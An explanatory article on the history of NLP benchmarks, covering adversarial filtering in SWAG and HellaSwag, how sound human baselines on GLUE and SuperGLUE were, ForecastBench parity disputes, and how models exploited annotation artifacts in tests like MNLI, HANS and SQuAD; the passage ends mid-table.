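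WinoGrande scores in the 2022 history rise to 84.6% and 89.4% in 2020, and then to 91.3% for UNICORN, a T5-based system trained on WinoGrande and other commonsense questions. Models tested without fine-tuning have scored lower. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists 87.5% for GPT-4 and 83.7% for Google's Gemma 2. None of these scores reaches the human level of 94.0%, so WinoGrande has outlasted the test it was meant to replace. Some of its questions are faulty, however, which may put the last few points out of reach.

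Researchers also used WinoGrande as training data. After training on it, RoBERTa reached 90.1% on the 273 original Winograd schemas, compared with 83.1% after training on a set of problems written by students. The higher score was within a few points of human accuracy, and Kocijan and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the Winograd challenge had largely been overcome.

The designers of the Winograd Schema Challenge concluded that it had failed as a test of common sense. It was easy for people and easy to mark, as they had hoped, but success on it implied much less than they had expected. They blamed their own assumption that a program would need the knowledge people use to resolve a pronoun, such as knowledge of sizes and containers. Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had warned Davis in an email of February 2011 that the challenge would inspire clever techniques for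 this one kind of sentence but no progress on understanding.

Part of their evidence was that models that chose the right noun often couldn't pick the correct explanation for the choice. That finding covers models up to about 2022, and current ones are far more capable.

Critics argued that a system fine-tuned on pronoun questions may learn only to answer them. GPT-3 scored 88.3% on the 273 Winograd schemas in 2020 without such fine-tuning, and the 2022 history acknowledges that the criticism doesn't cover models like it. Contamination is the more likely problem for GPT-3, because the schemas had been on the web for years.

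### SWAG, HellaSwag and adversarial filtering

When people write the wrong answers for a multiple-choice test, they leave annotation artifacts, such as a fondness for certain words. Adversarial filtering is an attempt to remove these by machine. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, introduced the method with a set of 113,000 questions about what happens next in a video. In one of them a woman takes a seat at a piano on stage, and the right ending is that she "nervously sets her fingers on the keys". The other three endings come from a language model. The researchers selected them as follows:

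1. A language model writes 1,023 possible wrong endings for each caption.
2. The program splits the questions at random into two parts. On the first part it trains classifiers to tell real endings from generated ones by their style, such as their length and choice of words.
3. On the second part, it looks for wrong endings that the classifiers rate below the real one. These are too easy to spot, so it replaces some of them with endings from the pool that the classifiers find more convincing.
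4. It makes a new random split and repeats the process until the classifiers do little better than guess.
5. Crowdworkers read the surviving endings, and the researchers drop those that are gibberish or better than the real one.

The classifiers began at about 60% accuracy and ended close to chance. The best full system tested in August 2018, which used ELMo's representations, scored 59.2%. A majority vote of five crowdworkers scored 88.0%, and one researcher, acting as an expert, scored 85.0%.

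BERT appeared two months later and scored 86.3%, which Devlin and colleagues reported was higher than the expert's score but lower than the five workers'. Whether it reached human parity therefore depends on which human score is the baseline, and the human scores come from only 100 questions, too few to settle the matter. A score of 88% on 100 questions has a standard error of about three points, which is larger than the gap between BERT and the five workers.

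In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated why SWAG had fallen so quickly. When they trained and tested BERT on the four endings alone, without the caption that the endings were supposed to continue, its accuracy dropped from 86.7% to 74.8%, still far above the 25% expected from guessing. When they also shuffled the words within each ending, it scored 60.4%, more than the ELMo system had scored with the captions and word order intact. BERT therefore needed neither the caption nor the word order for most questions. It had learned to recognise text from the language model that wrote the wrong endings.

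The choice of that language model was decisive. With BERT as the filter, the researchers could not get BERT's accuracy below about 75% on endings of the kind used in SWAG, however many they swapped. When the first GPT wrote the endings, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%. Adversarial filtering can select only from the endings the generator produces, and the prose of SWAG's older generator was too distinctive.

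HellaSwag used GPT to write the wrong endings and BERT to filter them. It drew its questions from how-to articles as well as video captions. BERT's accuracy fell to about 35% with one-sentence endings, 40% with two-sentence endings and 50% with three-sentence endings. Longer endings are harder for a filter to disguise, but they also give people more chances to notice an absurdity, so HellaSwag settled on two sentences as a compromise. One how-to question about driving has a wrong ending that advises stopping at a red light for no more than two seconds, which fits the topic but is plainly bad advice.

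In May 2019, people scored 95.6% on HellaSwag, a test of 70,000 questions, and BERT scored 47.3%. A version of BERT trained on SWAG, an earlier test of the same skill, scored only 34.6%. BERT also scored about five points lower on activities and topics missing from its training set than on those it included, while people did equally well on both.

HellaSwag lasted much longer than SWAG. Brown and colleagues reported in 2020 that the best fine-tuned model had reached 85.6%, and that GPT-3 scored 79.3% with a few worked examples. GPT-4 scored 95.3%, 0.3 points below people, according to OpenAI's technical report of March 2023. HellaSwag's designers had made it to be hard for BERT and expected to need new versions for later models. In their view, a task is solved only when nobody can build a new version that defeats the best models but is still easy for people.

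### CommonsenseQA and the science exams

CommonsenseQA has about 12,000 questions built from ConceptNet, a database that links everyday concepts by relations such as "used for" and "causes". For each question, a crowdworker started with several concepts that had the same relation to another concept, and wrote a question that only one of them answered. Each question has five options: the right answer, three other concepts from the database and one wrong answer that the worker made up. People scored 88.9%.

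The first system to pass human accuracy on CommonsenseQA was Microsoft's KEAR, in December 2021. *Human Parity on CommonsenseQA* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) reports a score of 89.4% for an ensemble. For each answer option, KEAR retrieves a ConceptNet link between the question and the option, dictionary definitions of the main concepts, and similar questions with their answers from the training data. It adds all this to the text that the language model reads, which raised a DeBERTa model's score on the development set from 83.8% to 90.8%. A fine-tuned GPT-3, more than 100 times as large as the DeBERTa model, scored 73.0%.

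The result shows that access to the right facts can make up for a model's smaller size, but the test suited this approach. Its questions were written from links in ConceptNet, which KEAR also searches, so KEAR could sometimes retrieve the link a worker had used to write the question. The ConceptNet links alone raised the DeBERTa model's score by 2.6 points, several times KEAR's half-point lead over people. Similar questions from the training data helped just as much.

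The Allen Institute for AI released AI2 ARC in March 2018, a set of 7,787 real science exam questions for schoolchildren. Of these, 2,590 form a Challenge Set of questions that both a search-based method and a word-association method got wrong. None of the systems the institute first tested did significantly better than guessing on the Challenge Set. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 96.3% on it.

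The institute's best-known success by then was Aristo, its own question-answering system. Peter Clark, Oren Etzioni and colleagues described it in *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (2019). In a public contest in 2016, the best system had scored 59.3% on eighth-grade science questions. Three years later, Aristo scored more than 90% on the eighth-grade New York Regents exam and more than 83% on the twelfth-grade exam. Both scores cover only the exams' multiple-choice questions without diagrams. Language models such as BERT and RoBERTa accounted for much of the improvement.

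### The slower cases

DROP, a reading test from 2019, requires arithmetic as well as comprehension. Given a report of a football game, for example, a system might have to find the lengths of two field goals and subtract one from the other. Experts in the task scored about 96 on the F1 measure, and the best system at release scored 47. GPT-4 reached 80.9 in March 2023 with a few examples in its prompt, and DeepSeek reported 92.2 for its R1 model in January 2025. Models took nearly six years to close most of the gap, and R1 was still about four points below the experts.

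MathQA, a set of multiple-choice mathematical word problems, may look like the most stubborn test in the group only because its reported system score is old. In their 2023 review, Declerck and colleagues put people at 87% and systems at 54.2%, and used the gap to argue that mathematical reasoning remained hard for machines. The review gives no date for the system score, but it appears to be the one that the 2019 MathQA paper reported for its own system. If so, the 33-point gap dates from the test's release and doesn't measure the models of 2023, let alone those of 2026.

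The evidence that XTREME held out is better. Researchers released it in 2020 to test whether a system that learns a task from English examples can do it in other languages. It has nine tasks and covers dozens of languages from 12 families. In the 2023 review, people outscored the best system on every task, and by eight points overall. By then, several systems in turn had taken first place on the English tests of the same period. The contrast suggests that systems improved quickly on GLUE and SQuAD partly because English has abundant text and labelled examples, which most other languages lack. But a harder successor, XTREME-R, came out in 2021, so fewer teams had reason to keep working on the original.

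ARC-AGI, which is unrelated to AI2 ARC, tests how efficiently a system learns something new. François Chollet, then at Google, published it in November 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and one rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule, which might be to fill every enclosed shape with yellow, and apply it to a new grid. Language models receive the grids as rows of numbers. Because every puzzle has its own rule, memorising facts or practising on thousands of similar examples helps little.

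Scores on ARC-AGI barely rose for four years, even as models grew larger and improved on other tests. According to ARC Prize, which runs the competition, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o about 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the competition's spending limit and 87.5% with about 170 times as much computation. The higher score passed the 85% threshold for the competition's main prize. The jump came from a change of method, in which OpenAI trained o3 to reason at length before answering. OpenAI had also included some of the test's public training puzzles in the training data.

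## How sound were the human scores that the models beat?

Researchers usually measured human scores by paying crowdworkers to answer a sample of the questions after a short practice round. These scores understate, by an uncertain amount, what careful, well-prepared people can do. Models first passed the human scores on GLUE and SuperGLUE by about a point or less, so small errors in those scores could change which was ahead at the time.

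### How Nangia and Bowman measured people on GLUE

Nangia and Bowman hired workers through the Hybrid platform and paid them an average of $17 an hour for the main task. Each worker first read short instructions and practised on 20 examples, five to a page, with a button that revealed the official answers. Anyone who got fewer than 65% right could not continue. But the platform couldn't stop workers from changing their answers after pressing the button, so the practice round was a weak filter.

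The researchers then drew 500 test questions at random for each task, or 145 for the tiny WNLI set, and collected five workers' answers to each. They took the majority answer as the human one, except on the sentence-similarity task, where they averaged the five ratings. GLUE's website doesn't accept partial sets of answers, so they sent theirs privately to the organisers for marking.

The human average of 87.1 on GLUE comes from majority votes of five crowdworkers. Voting cancels out individual mistakes, so a typical worker alone would probably have scored lower. More training or expertise would probably have raised the score. On CoLA, the grammar task, linguistics doctoral students had scored 71.3 in an earlier study, also by majority vote of five, compared with 66.4 for the crowdworkers. Using the students' score would raise the human average on GLUE to about 87.6, still below the 88.4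 that XLNet scored when it passed the original average.

### The Quora questions

The models' largest lead over people on GLUE was on the Quora question pairs. People scored 80.4% on accuracy and 59.5 on F1, while BERT scored 89.3% and 72.1. BERT had trained on 364,000 labelled pairs. Nangia and Bowman did not have the material that Quora had used to create the dataset, and they found it hard to write short instructions that matched its labels.

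The printed examples show why. According to the official labels, asking how to prepare for a job interview is the same as asking how to prepare for a first job interview, and asking for the easiest and cheapest way to lose weight fast is the same as asking for the easiest and fastest ways. But asking which European countries offer Indians mostly free university education is different from asking which countries offer Indian students free education. A reader could defend any of these labels, but would struggle to predict all three from 20 examples.

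Nangia and Bowman also trained BERT on fewer Quora pairs. Its F1 was 55.8 with 1,000 pairs and 61.0 with 5,000, so it needed between 1,000 and 5,000 pairs to match people who had practised on 20. BERT's 12.6-point lead therefore reflects its familiarity with Quora's labels more than its grasp of paraphrase. That familiarity would help a company apply the same labels to new questions, but most people wouldn't call it superhuman reading.

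BERT beat people on the Quora pairs, MRPC and QNLI. If people had matched BERT on all three tasks, their overall GLUE average would have been about 88.8, slightly above XLNet's score. This correction is generous to people because it assumes they would learn the labelling conventions with more practice, which Nangia and Bowman thought possible but did not test.

### When all five workers agreed

To find out how much unclear instructions had lowered people's scores, Nangia and Bowman looked separately at the questions on which all five workers gave the same answer. With help from the GLUE and BERT teams, they scored BERT on the same questions.

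| Task | People, all questions | BERT, all questions | People, unanimous questions | BERT, unanimous questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora pairs (F1) | 59.5 | 72.1 | 74.1 | 78.0 |
| MRPC (F1) | 86.3 | 89.3 | 93.6 | 92.7 |
| QNLI | 91.2 | 92.7 | 95.1 | 93.6 |
| WNLI | 95.9 | 65.1 | 97.5 | 59.3 |
| Average of nine tasks | 87.1 | 80.5 | 93.7 | 83.5 |

The human average of 93.7 covers only questions chosen because people agreed on the answers, so it doesn't estimate what people would score on the whole test. The questions left out, which divided people, are also the ones a panel is most likely to get wrong. If researchers trained five copies of BERT and kept only the questions on which all five agreed, BERT's score would probably rise too.

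BERT's score on the unanimous questions serves as a control, because if the excluded questions had been hard for everyone, removing them should have raised BERT's score about as much as people's. BERT gained 3.0 points and people gained 6.6. Nangia and Bowman concluded that vague guidelines had lowered people's scores, especially on the two paraphrase tasks, and that large training sets had given BERT an advantage. The human lead on MRPC and QNLI supports this. But BERT did no better than a constant answer on WNLI, so its drop to 59.3 on that task probably reflects only a different mix of answers. Without that drop, the gap would have widened by 3.0 points instead of 3.6.

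BERT stayed ahead of the human workers on the Quora pairs. Even when all five workers agreed, their answer contradicted the official label on 10.6% of the pairs, compared with 7.5% for BERT. Five people can make the same mistake, but such frequent disagreement with the labels suggests that they follow a convention outsiders don't share.

### The 2023 critique

By 2023, people ranked 8th on SuperGLUE's leaderboard and 30th on SQuAD 2.0's. Declerck and colleagues nevertheless argued that claims of superhuman performance were unfounded, because the comparisons had favoured machines over people. They objected that people had answered only a fraction of the questions, people were scored differently on different tasks, some workers had earned very little, and the answer keys contained errors. The table lists the conditions for SuperGLUE's eight main tasks. A minus sign means people scored higher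 than the best model.

| Task | Questions people answered | Hourly pay | Best model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 100 of 3,245 | $23.75 | 3.4 |
| CB | 100 of 250 | $23.75 | 2.8 |
| COPA | 100 of 500 | $23.75 | −0.6 |
| MultiRC | All 166 | Unknown | 7.8 |
| ReCoRD | All 10,000 | $3.60 | 4.7 |
| RTE | 500 of 3,000 | $17.00 | 2.4 |
| WiC | 300 of 1,400 | Unknown | −2.3 |
| WSC | All 146 | $23.75 | −1.4 |

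Testing people on a random sample of questions makes their score less precise but doesn't systematically lower it. On BoolQ, a human score of 89 on 100 questions has a standard error of about three points, so the model's lead of 3.4 could be chance. On RTE, the best model's lead is only just too large to be chance, and none of the other four leading models beat people by more than half a point. Sampling error can also make the human score too high. A panel that gets 3% of COPA questions wrong on average would still have about a one in twenty chance of answering 100 in a row correctly, so the human panel's true accuracy may be below the best model's 99.4.

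The models' two largest leads are on MultiRC and ReCoRD, where people answered every question. Across all eight tasks, the human average of 89.8 has a standard error of about half a point from sampling. DeBERTa's half-point lead over people in January 2021 could therefore easily be due to chance, but the best later system's 1.5-point lead probably isn't.

The scoring objection applies to WiC and SQuAD 1.1. Most SuperGLUE tasks use a majority vote, but the human score on WiC is the average of individual scores that ranged from 79 to 82. A vote would probably have raised it, but people were already ahead on that task. On SQuAD 1.1, the researchers took one worker's answer as the human answer and compared it with the others', which probably underestimates people. SQuAD 2.0 used a majority vote of about five answers per question. Even under this fairer rule, the best system led by 4.1 points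 of exact match, compared with 8.3 on SQuAD 1.1. The tests differ in other ways, so the scoring rule may not explain the whole difference.

Poor pay is harder to dismiss as a reason for low human scores. The workers who set the human score on ReCoRD earned an average of $3.60 an hour. SQuAD 1.1's workers earned $9 an hour, and the suggested pace was five questions in two minutes. Declerck and colleagues suggest that low pay may explain much of the gap between models and humans on ReCoRD, and perhaps the low human score on MultiRC, whose pay rate is unknown. Models lead by less, or not at all, on the tasks that paid $23.75 an hour. But these tasks also differ in content, and their organisers admitted only workers who had at least matched the median in practice, so the pattern does not isolate the effect of pay.

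Better-paid people would have to recover more than half of the 8.3 points lost on ReCoRD to match the best model there, and over two fifths of the points lost on MultiRC. Matching the best model on both tasks would raise the human average on SuperGLUE by roughly a point and a half, to about the level of the best system. Careless work on those two tasks could therefore account for the best system's entire lead, although the critique includes no experiment on how much better people do when paid more.

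Errors in the answer keys are easy to find. A MultiRC question asks how old the art collector Cornelius Gurlitt was when he died, and the text gives his age as 81. The key marks "At the age of 81" and "80 years old" as correct but "81" as wrong. In BoolQ, the answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel is "yes", although the passage calls shower gel an acceptable substitute for shampoo. Declerck and colleagues also asked 25 people at a conference in Copenhagen about six WiC items, and the majority disagreed with the key on three. The six items were not a random sample, so this result doesn't give an error rate for the whole test.

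Correcting a key changes the ranking only if the errors favour one side. Suppose that a fraction e of the answers in a yes-or-no test are wrong at random, and that someone's true accuracy is a. The expected score is

score = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e = e + a × (1 − 2e)

If 10% of the answer key is wrong, a true accuracy of 98% produces a score of 88.4%, and a true accuracy of 90% produces 82%. Random errors bring the two scores closer together but don't change their order. For a less accurate model to outscore people because of a faulty key, the errors must follow a pattern that the model can learn from the training data.

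Some answer keys do contain such patterns. In CB, the key tends to mark a claim false when the speaker says "I don't think" before it, although strictly those words leave open whether the claim is true. A model can learn this convention from examples, but a careful person may not follow it. As further evidence that systems had learned the quirks of the keys, Declerck and colleagues cite their lower scores in some tasks on Nangia and Bowman's unanimous questions than on the full test. BERT's results give this little support. On the unanimous questions, its score fell only on WNLI, where the drop means little, and on one of the two correlations for sentence similarity, and it rose on every other measure.

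Nangia and Bowman were open about the weakness of their human score. They subtitled their paper "A Conservative Estimate" and wrote that people could do better, particularly with more training. Models also passed several of the corrected human scores, such as the GLUE score that uses the linguists' result on CoLA and the majority-vote score on SQuAD 2.0. Declerck and colleagues concede that their evidence doesn't show that people are better than the systems either. The dates on which models first reached parity on GLUE and SuperGLUE are the most doubtful, because the margins were small. Large leads on tests that people took in full are less doubtful, though nobody can rule out that better-motivated workers would have closed those gaps too.

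### A similar dispute in 2026

ForecastBench scores probability estimates for events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in any model's training data. Its top human score comes from superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events in many fields. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment replied in *Not So Fast* that the comparison used "a frozen human baseline" from July 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the outcome because it sells its own superforecasters' forecasts to governments and companies.

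Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *ForecastBench*, describe how they obtained the human score. They gave 39 superforecasters nine days and 20 random questions each, from a set of 200. The median forecast on each question, usually from about eight people, counted as the human one. They marked it with the Brier score,

(f − o)²

where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Superforecasters averaged 0.096, members of the public 0.121 and the best model 0.122.

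Later models answered different questions from the superforecasters, and those questions could have been easier or harder. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that ForecastBench adjusts each score for the question's estimated difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had no questions in common with the superforecasters, so the comparison relied entirely on models that had shared questions with both. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time.

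Even if the adjustment is sound, the results do not establish parity. A test of whether the leading system, by the company Cassi AI, was as accurate as the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data could not distinguish the two. Early rankings on the site can also be unstable. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard, but by mid-April three of them had dropped below as more results came in, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

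Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked "largely alone", when its own research shows that teams do better. This is partly wrong, because Karger and colleagues let the participants see one another's forecasts and discuss the questions about halfway through the nine days. But the researchers guaranteed only three forecasts per question, whereas Good Judgment says it normally uses at least 16 people and lets them update their forecasts as news arrives. A better-resourced team might well have scored higher.

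Another complaint is that models copy market prices. Half of the overall score comes from questions on prediction markets and forecasting sites, and models on the main leaderboard can use the current market price. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus (2026) compared entrants' forecasts on these questions with the market prices they had received, and found that none reliably beat the price after correcting for the number of comparisons. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

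The best check on the frozen score is a contest in which people and machines answer the same questions at the same time. The forecasting site Metaculus runs one, with ten professional forecasters chosen for their record on the site. In spring 2026 they had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts, which were hidden from the machines. If an event happens, the machines' score relative to the professionals is

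100 × ln(machines' probability / professionals' probability)

A negative score means the professionals did better. In the second quarter of 2025, the ten best bots together averaged −20.03, which corresponds to giving the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. Good Judgment said Metaculus's professionals had won every contest "by a large margin", but by spring 2026 the bots' average was −1.25, too close to zero to establish a human lead.

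Wilson (2026) reported in December, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, that the difference fell to −0.26 points in the summer contest. People still held the top four places in the individual ranking. The contest doesn't show how a full Good Judgment team would do, because Metaculus's professionals are a different group from Good Judgment's superforecasters. But it does answer the objection about the frozen score, because people had no clear lead even when their forecasts were up to date and made with discussion. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions for ForecastBench in autumn 2026.

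## Did models pass by exploiting flaws in the tests?

Models exploited flaws in several of the tests. BERT's near-human score on one test of argument comprehension came entirely from word patterns. On the largest entailment tests, similar patterns raised the scores of 2018 systems by up to about 13 points. Newer models still use such patterns where they exist, but they also do well on questions without them. Contamination and errors in answer keys explain much less of the models' high scores, at least where researchers have been able to check.

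### Entailment with half the question missing

Crowdworkers wrote the questions in the two largest entailment datasets, SNLI (released by Stanford in 2015) and MNLI (part of GLUE). A worker read a sentence, called the premise, and wrote three hypotheses: one that must be true if the premise is true, one that might be true and one that must be false. A system reads the premise with one hypothesis and has to decide which of the three kinds the hypothesis is.

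Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It scored 67.0% on SNLI and 53.9% on MNLI, while always giving the most common label scores about 35%. The classifier should have done little better than that, because nobody can know whether "The pets are sitting on a couch" is true without the premise.

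The workers' habits had revealed the answers. To write a false sentence quickly, they often used "no", "never" or "nobody". To write a true one, they replaced a specific word such as "dog" with a general one such as "animal". To write one that might be true, they added a purpose or a cause. Some of these habits may come from SNLI's instructions, which included an example about two dogs in a field. The true sentence in that example used "animals" and "outdoors", and the possible one used "to catch a stick".

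The problem was common but not universal. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar experiment on ten entailment datasets. On six, their classifier did better than always guessing the most common label. The largest gains were on SNLI and MNLI, where workers wrote a sentence to fit a given label. On one dataset generated by a program from older annotations, the classifier scored 86.6%, six points more than the best published system, which read both sentences.

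To see how much real systems relied on these clues, Gururangan and colleagues split the test questions into easy ones, which their classifier had answered correctly from the hypothesis alone, and hard ones, which it had not. The table shows the accuracy of three strong systems of the time on MNLI.

| System | All questions | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 72.0 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| ESIM | 74.1 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
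| DIIN | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

DIIN scored 12.9 points lower on the hard questions than on the whole test. Because the clues tend to favour a wrong answer on the hard questions, they probably added no more than that to its overall score. The corresponding drop on SNLI was 13.8 points. But from DAM to DIIN, accuracy rose by 8.3 points on the hard questions and only 2.3 on the easy ones. Better systems improved mainly where the clues did not help, although they also had more room to improve there.

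An extra 12.9 points on MNLI would raise GLUE's nine-task average by 1.4, slightly more than XLNet's lead when it first passed the human score. XLNet was a much stronger system than DIIN and probably gained less from the clues, but the possible gain is another reason to treat the date when models matched people on GLUE as approximate.

Recent models depend less on the clues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, repeated the split with a classifier of about the same accuracy. OLMo 3 32B, an open model that they did not fine-tune on MNLI, answered 93.6% of the easy questions and 87.4% of the hard ones, a gap of 6.2 points, compared with 23.5 for DIIN. Their classifier scored below chance on RTE, GLUE's small entailment task, so this flaw cannot explain why models outscored people there.

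### Rules that usually give the right answer

A system can also use both sentences and still apply the wrong rule. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MNLI had learned to label a sentence as following from the premise whenever its words appear there. To find out, they built HANS, a test of 30,000 sentence pairs from 30 templates. Such rules give the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. They tested a version of BERT that scored 84% on MNLI. Guessing would yield 50% in each column of the table.

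| Rule: the second sentence follows if it... | Misleading example | BERT, rule is right | BERT, rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only words from the first | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" | 95 | 16 |
| Is an unbroken string of words from the first | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" | 99 | 4 |
| Is a complete grammatical unit of the first | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" | 98 | 16 |

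Crowdworkers averaged 76% on a sample of HANS, and three linguists averaged 97%. The sentences are harder than MNLI's, but the crowdworkers scored about the same whichever answer was correct, so their errors were ordinary mistakes. BERT, in contrast, almost always followed the rules.

MNLI has few training examples that would teach BERT not to rely on word overlap. In 2,158 examples, the second sentence uses only words from the first and follows from it. In another 261, the second sentence uses only words from the first but does not follow from it, and half of those contain a negation that a model could treat as a special case.

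The same counts show that these rules explain very little of BERT's score. Together, the two groups make up 0.6% of MNLI's 392,702 training examples. If the test questions are similar, complete reliance on the first rule would account for well under one point of the score. A looser tendency to rely on shared words could affect more questions, but McCoy and colleagues did not measure that. HANS exposed a serious gap in what BERT had learned about grammar, and MNLI had too few relevant questions to detect it.

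BERT could learn the distinction when trained on examples of it. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new examples from the HANS templates to the training data, and BERT's score rose to about 100% on all six parts of HANS, while its MNLI score rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%. Some of this improvement came from memorising the templates. When the researchers left certain templates out of the training data, BERT still did perfectly on sentences that swapped subject and object, but it scored zero on passive sentences. The extra training also raised accuracy on the misleading cases in some unrelated comparisons, from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

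BERT's failure on HANS is easy to reproduce. *UNMASK* (2026), which compares ways of removing shortcuts, reports that a BERT model with ordinary training scored 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% on the test's three misleading parts. Of the adjustments that left the model's other answers intact, the most effective raised these scores to 55%, 19% and 35%.

Larger models do better without any such adjustment. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3.1 and Mistral models a few worked examples in the prompt. The largest scored well above 70% on HANS as a whole, compared with an average of about 55% for McCoy's BERT. An overall score can hide a weakness on the misleading half, but these models clearly relied on the rules less than BERT, which followed them almost all the time.

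### An argument test that BERT solved with word cues

Each question in the 2018 Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task gives a claim, a reason for it and two possible assumptions. The system has to choose the assumption that makes the reason support the claim. In one question, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

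BERT's best run scored 77%, after training on only 1,210 examples. People without training averaged 79.8% and people with training 90.9%. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found BERT's score surprising because the questions require outside knowledge, such as what a search engine is. When they retrained BERT on only the two assumptions in each question, without the claims and reasons, its best run still scored 71%.

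One of the clues was the word "not". In 64% of the questions, exactly one of the two assumptions contains it, and that assumption is the right one 61% of the time. Someone who always chose it, and guessed on the other questions, would score

0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.50 ≈ 0.57

or 57%. On the test questions alone, the same strategy yields less than 52%, so BERT must have combined many clues of this sort.

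Niven and Kao removed all the clues at once. They added a copy of every question with the claim reversed, so that the other assumption became the right one. For example, when the reversed claim is that Google is a harmful monopoly, the assumption about redirecting supports it. Every word in the assumptions now appeared equally often in right and wrong answers. BERT's best score fell to 53% and its average to 50%, the score expected from guessing. The clues therefore explained essentially all of the 27 points by which BERT's best run had beaten chance.

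Niven and Kao concluded that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". That fairly describes the model they trained, but it doesn't show what BERT could have learned from more examples without such clues.

### Distracting sentences in SQuAD

SQuAD's weakness was that a system could often find the answer by looking for a sentence that resembled the question. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, exploited this by adding one misleading sentence to the end of a paragraph. They produced it as follows:

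1. A program changes key words in the question. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. It chooses a false answer of a suitable type, in this case "Central Park".
3. It combines the two in a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Crowdworkers correct the grammar and reject any sentence that contradicts the true answer.

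Jia and Liang added a sentence to each test passage. It shared many words with the question but didn't answer it. When they used whichever approved version of the sentence lowered the score most, the average F1 of sixteen published systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Human F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5, but much of that drop came from counting people's worst result across several versions, so a mistake on any one of them lowered the score. When one version was chosen at random, people lost 3.4 points and the systems lost about 29.

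The experiment shows that a system could score in the high 70s or above on SQuAD without reliably telling a relevant sentence from a similar but irrelevant one. But the systems it tested were all trained on SQuAD from scratch, before BERT, and none had yet matched people on the ordinary test, so the experiment alone does not discredit the human-level scores of 2018 and 2019.

Ordinary rewording lowers scores far less than adding a sentence designed to mislead. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2025) replaced SQuAD paragraphs with other versions from Wikipedia's edit history and kept the questions whose answers still appeared. It tested sixteen fine-tuned models, including BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. F1 fell by at most 1.0% on SQuAD 1.1 and 1.5% on SQuAD 2.0, and by at most 3.1% on the answerable questions of SQuAD 2.0. Losses this small would not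 normally erase the best system's 3.8-point lead over people on SQuAD 2.0 by June 2021.

The location of an editor's change mattered more than its type. Among answerable cases, the sentence containing the answer was intact in 71.5% of those that all the models still got right, but in only 34.5% of those that at least one model got wrong.

### Bowman's reply

By 2021, researchers were citing such failures as evidence about models that nobody had tested in this way. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) cited a prize-winning 2020 paper that used Jia and Liang's results to support a claim about "current deep learning systems". Those results came from systems with twice the error rate of newer ones. On the version of the test with the most damaging sentences, F1 rose from 39 for the best system of 2017 to 64 for BERT and 69 for XLNet.

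Bowman also looked at ten randomly chosen papers from the analysis track of a major 2021 conference. Five studied only BERT, and none studied a model released after the summer of 2019. The analyses typically came nearly three years after the model's release. Anyone who read the latest literature would therefore have compared the successes of new models with the weaknesses of old ones. The gap between old and new models could be large. On SuperGLUE's pronoun task, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa scored 96%.

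He also objects to tests made up of questions that some model got wrong. For ANLI, an entailment test from 2020, people wrote hypotheses to fool a particular model, and the researchers kept the ones that succeeded. A low score on such a test is hard to interpret, because a similar model will do badly on it however able it is. People also disagree about many entailment questions, so one could in principle assemble a set on which a careful person would score zero. This caution applies to Madaan and colleagues' finding that even the largest Llama 3.1 model scored no more than 70% on ANLI. It applies less to HANS, whose questions come from fixed templates.

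Bowman accepted the original findings and agreed that exaggerated claims of success were harmful. But he worried that researchers who understated what models could do would lose credibility and be less prepared for the effects of better ones.

Later tests support his main point but complicate his example. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023) used a variant of the distracting-sentence test in *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?* The fine-tuned models in the table were trained on SQuAD, while the two GPT models received one worked example in the prompt.

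| Test | System | F1, ordinary questions | F1, with distraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and Liang's set | ReasoNet (2017) | 81 | 39 |
| Jia and Liang's set | BERT | 87 | 64 |
| Jia and Liang's set | XLNet | 89 | 69 |
| Variant | BERT | 87.1 | 32.5 |
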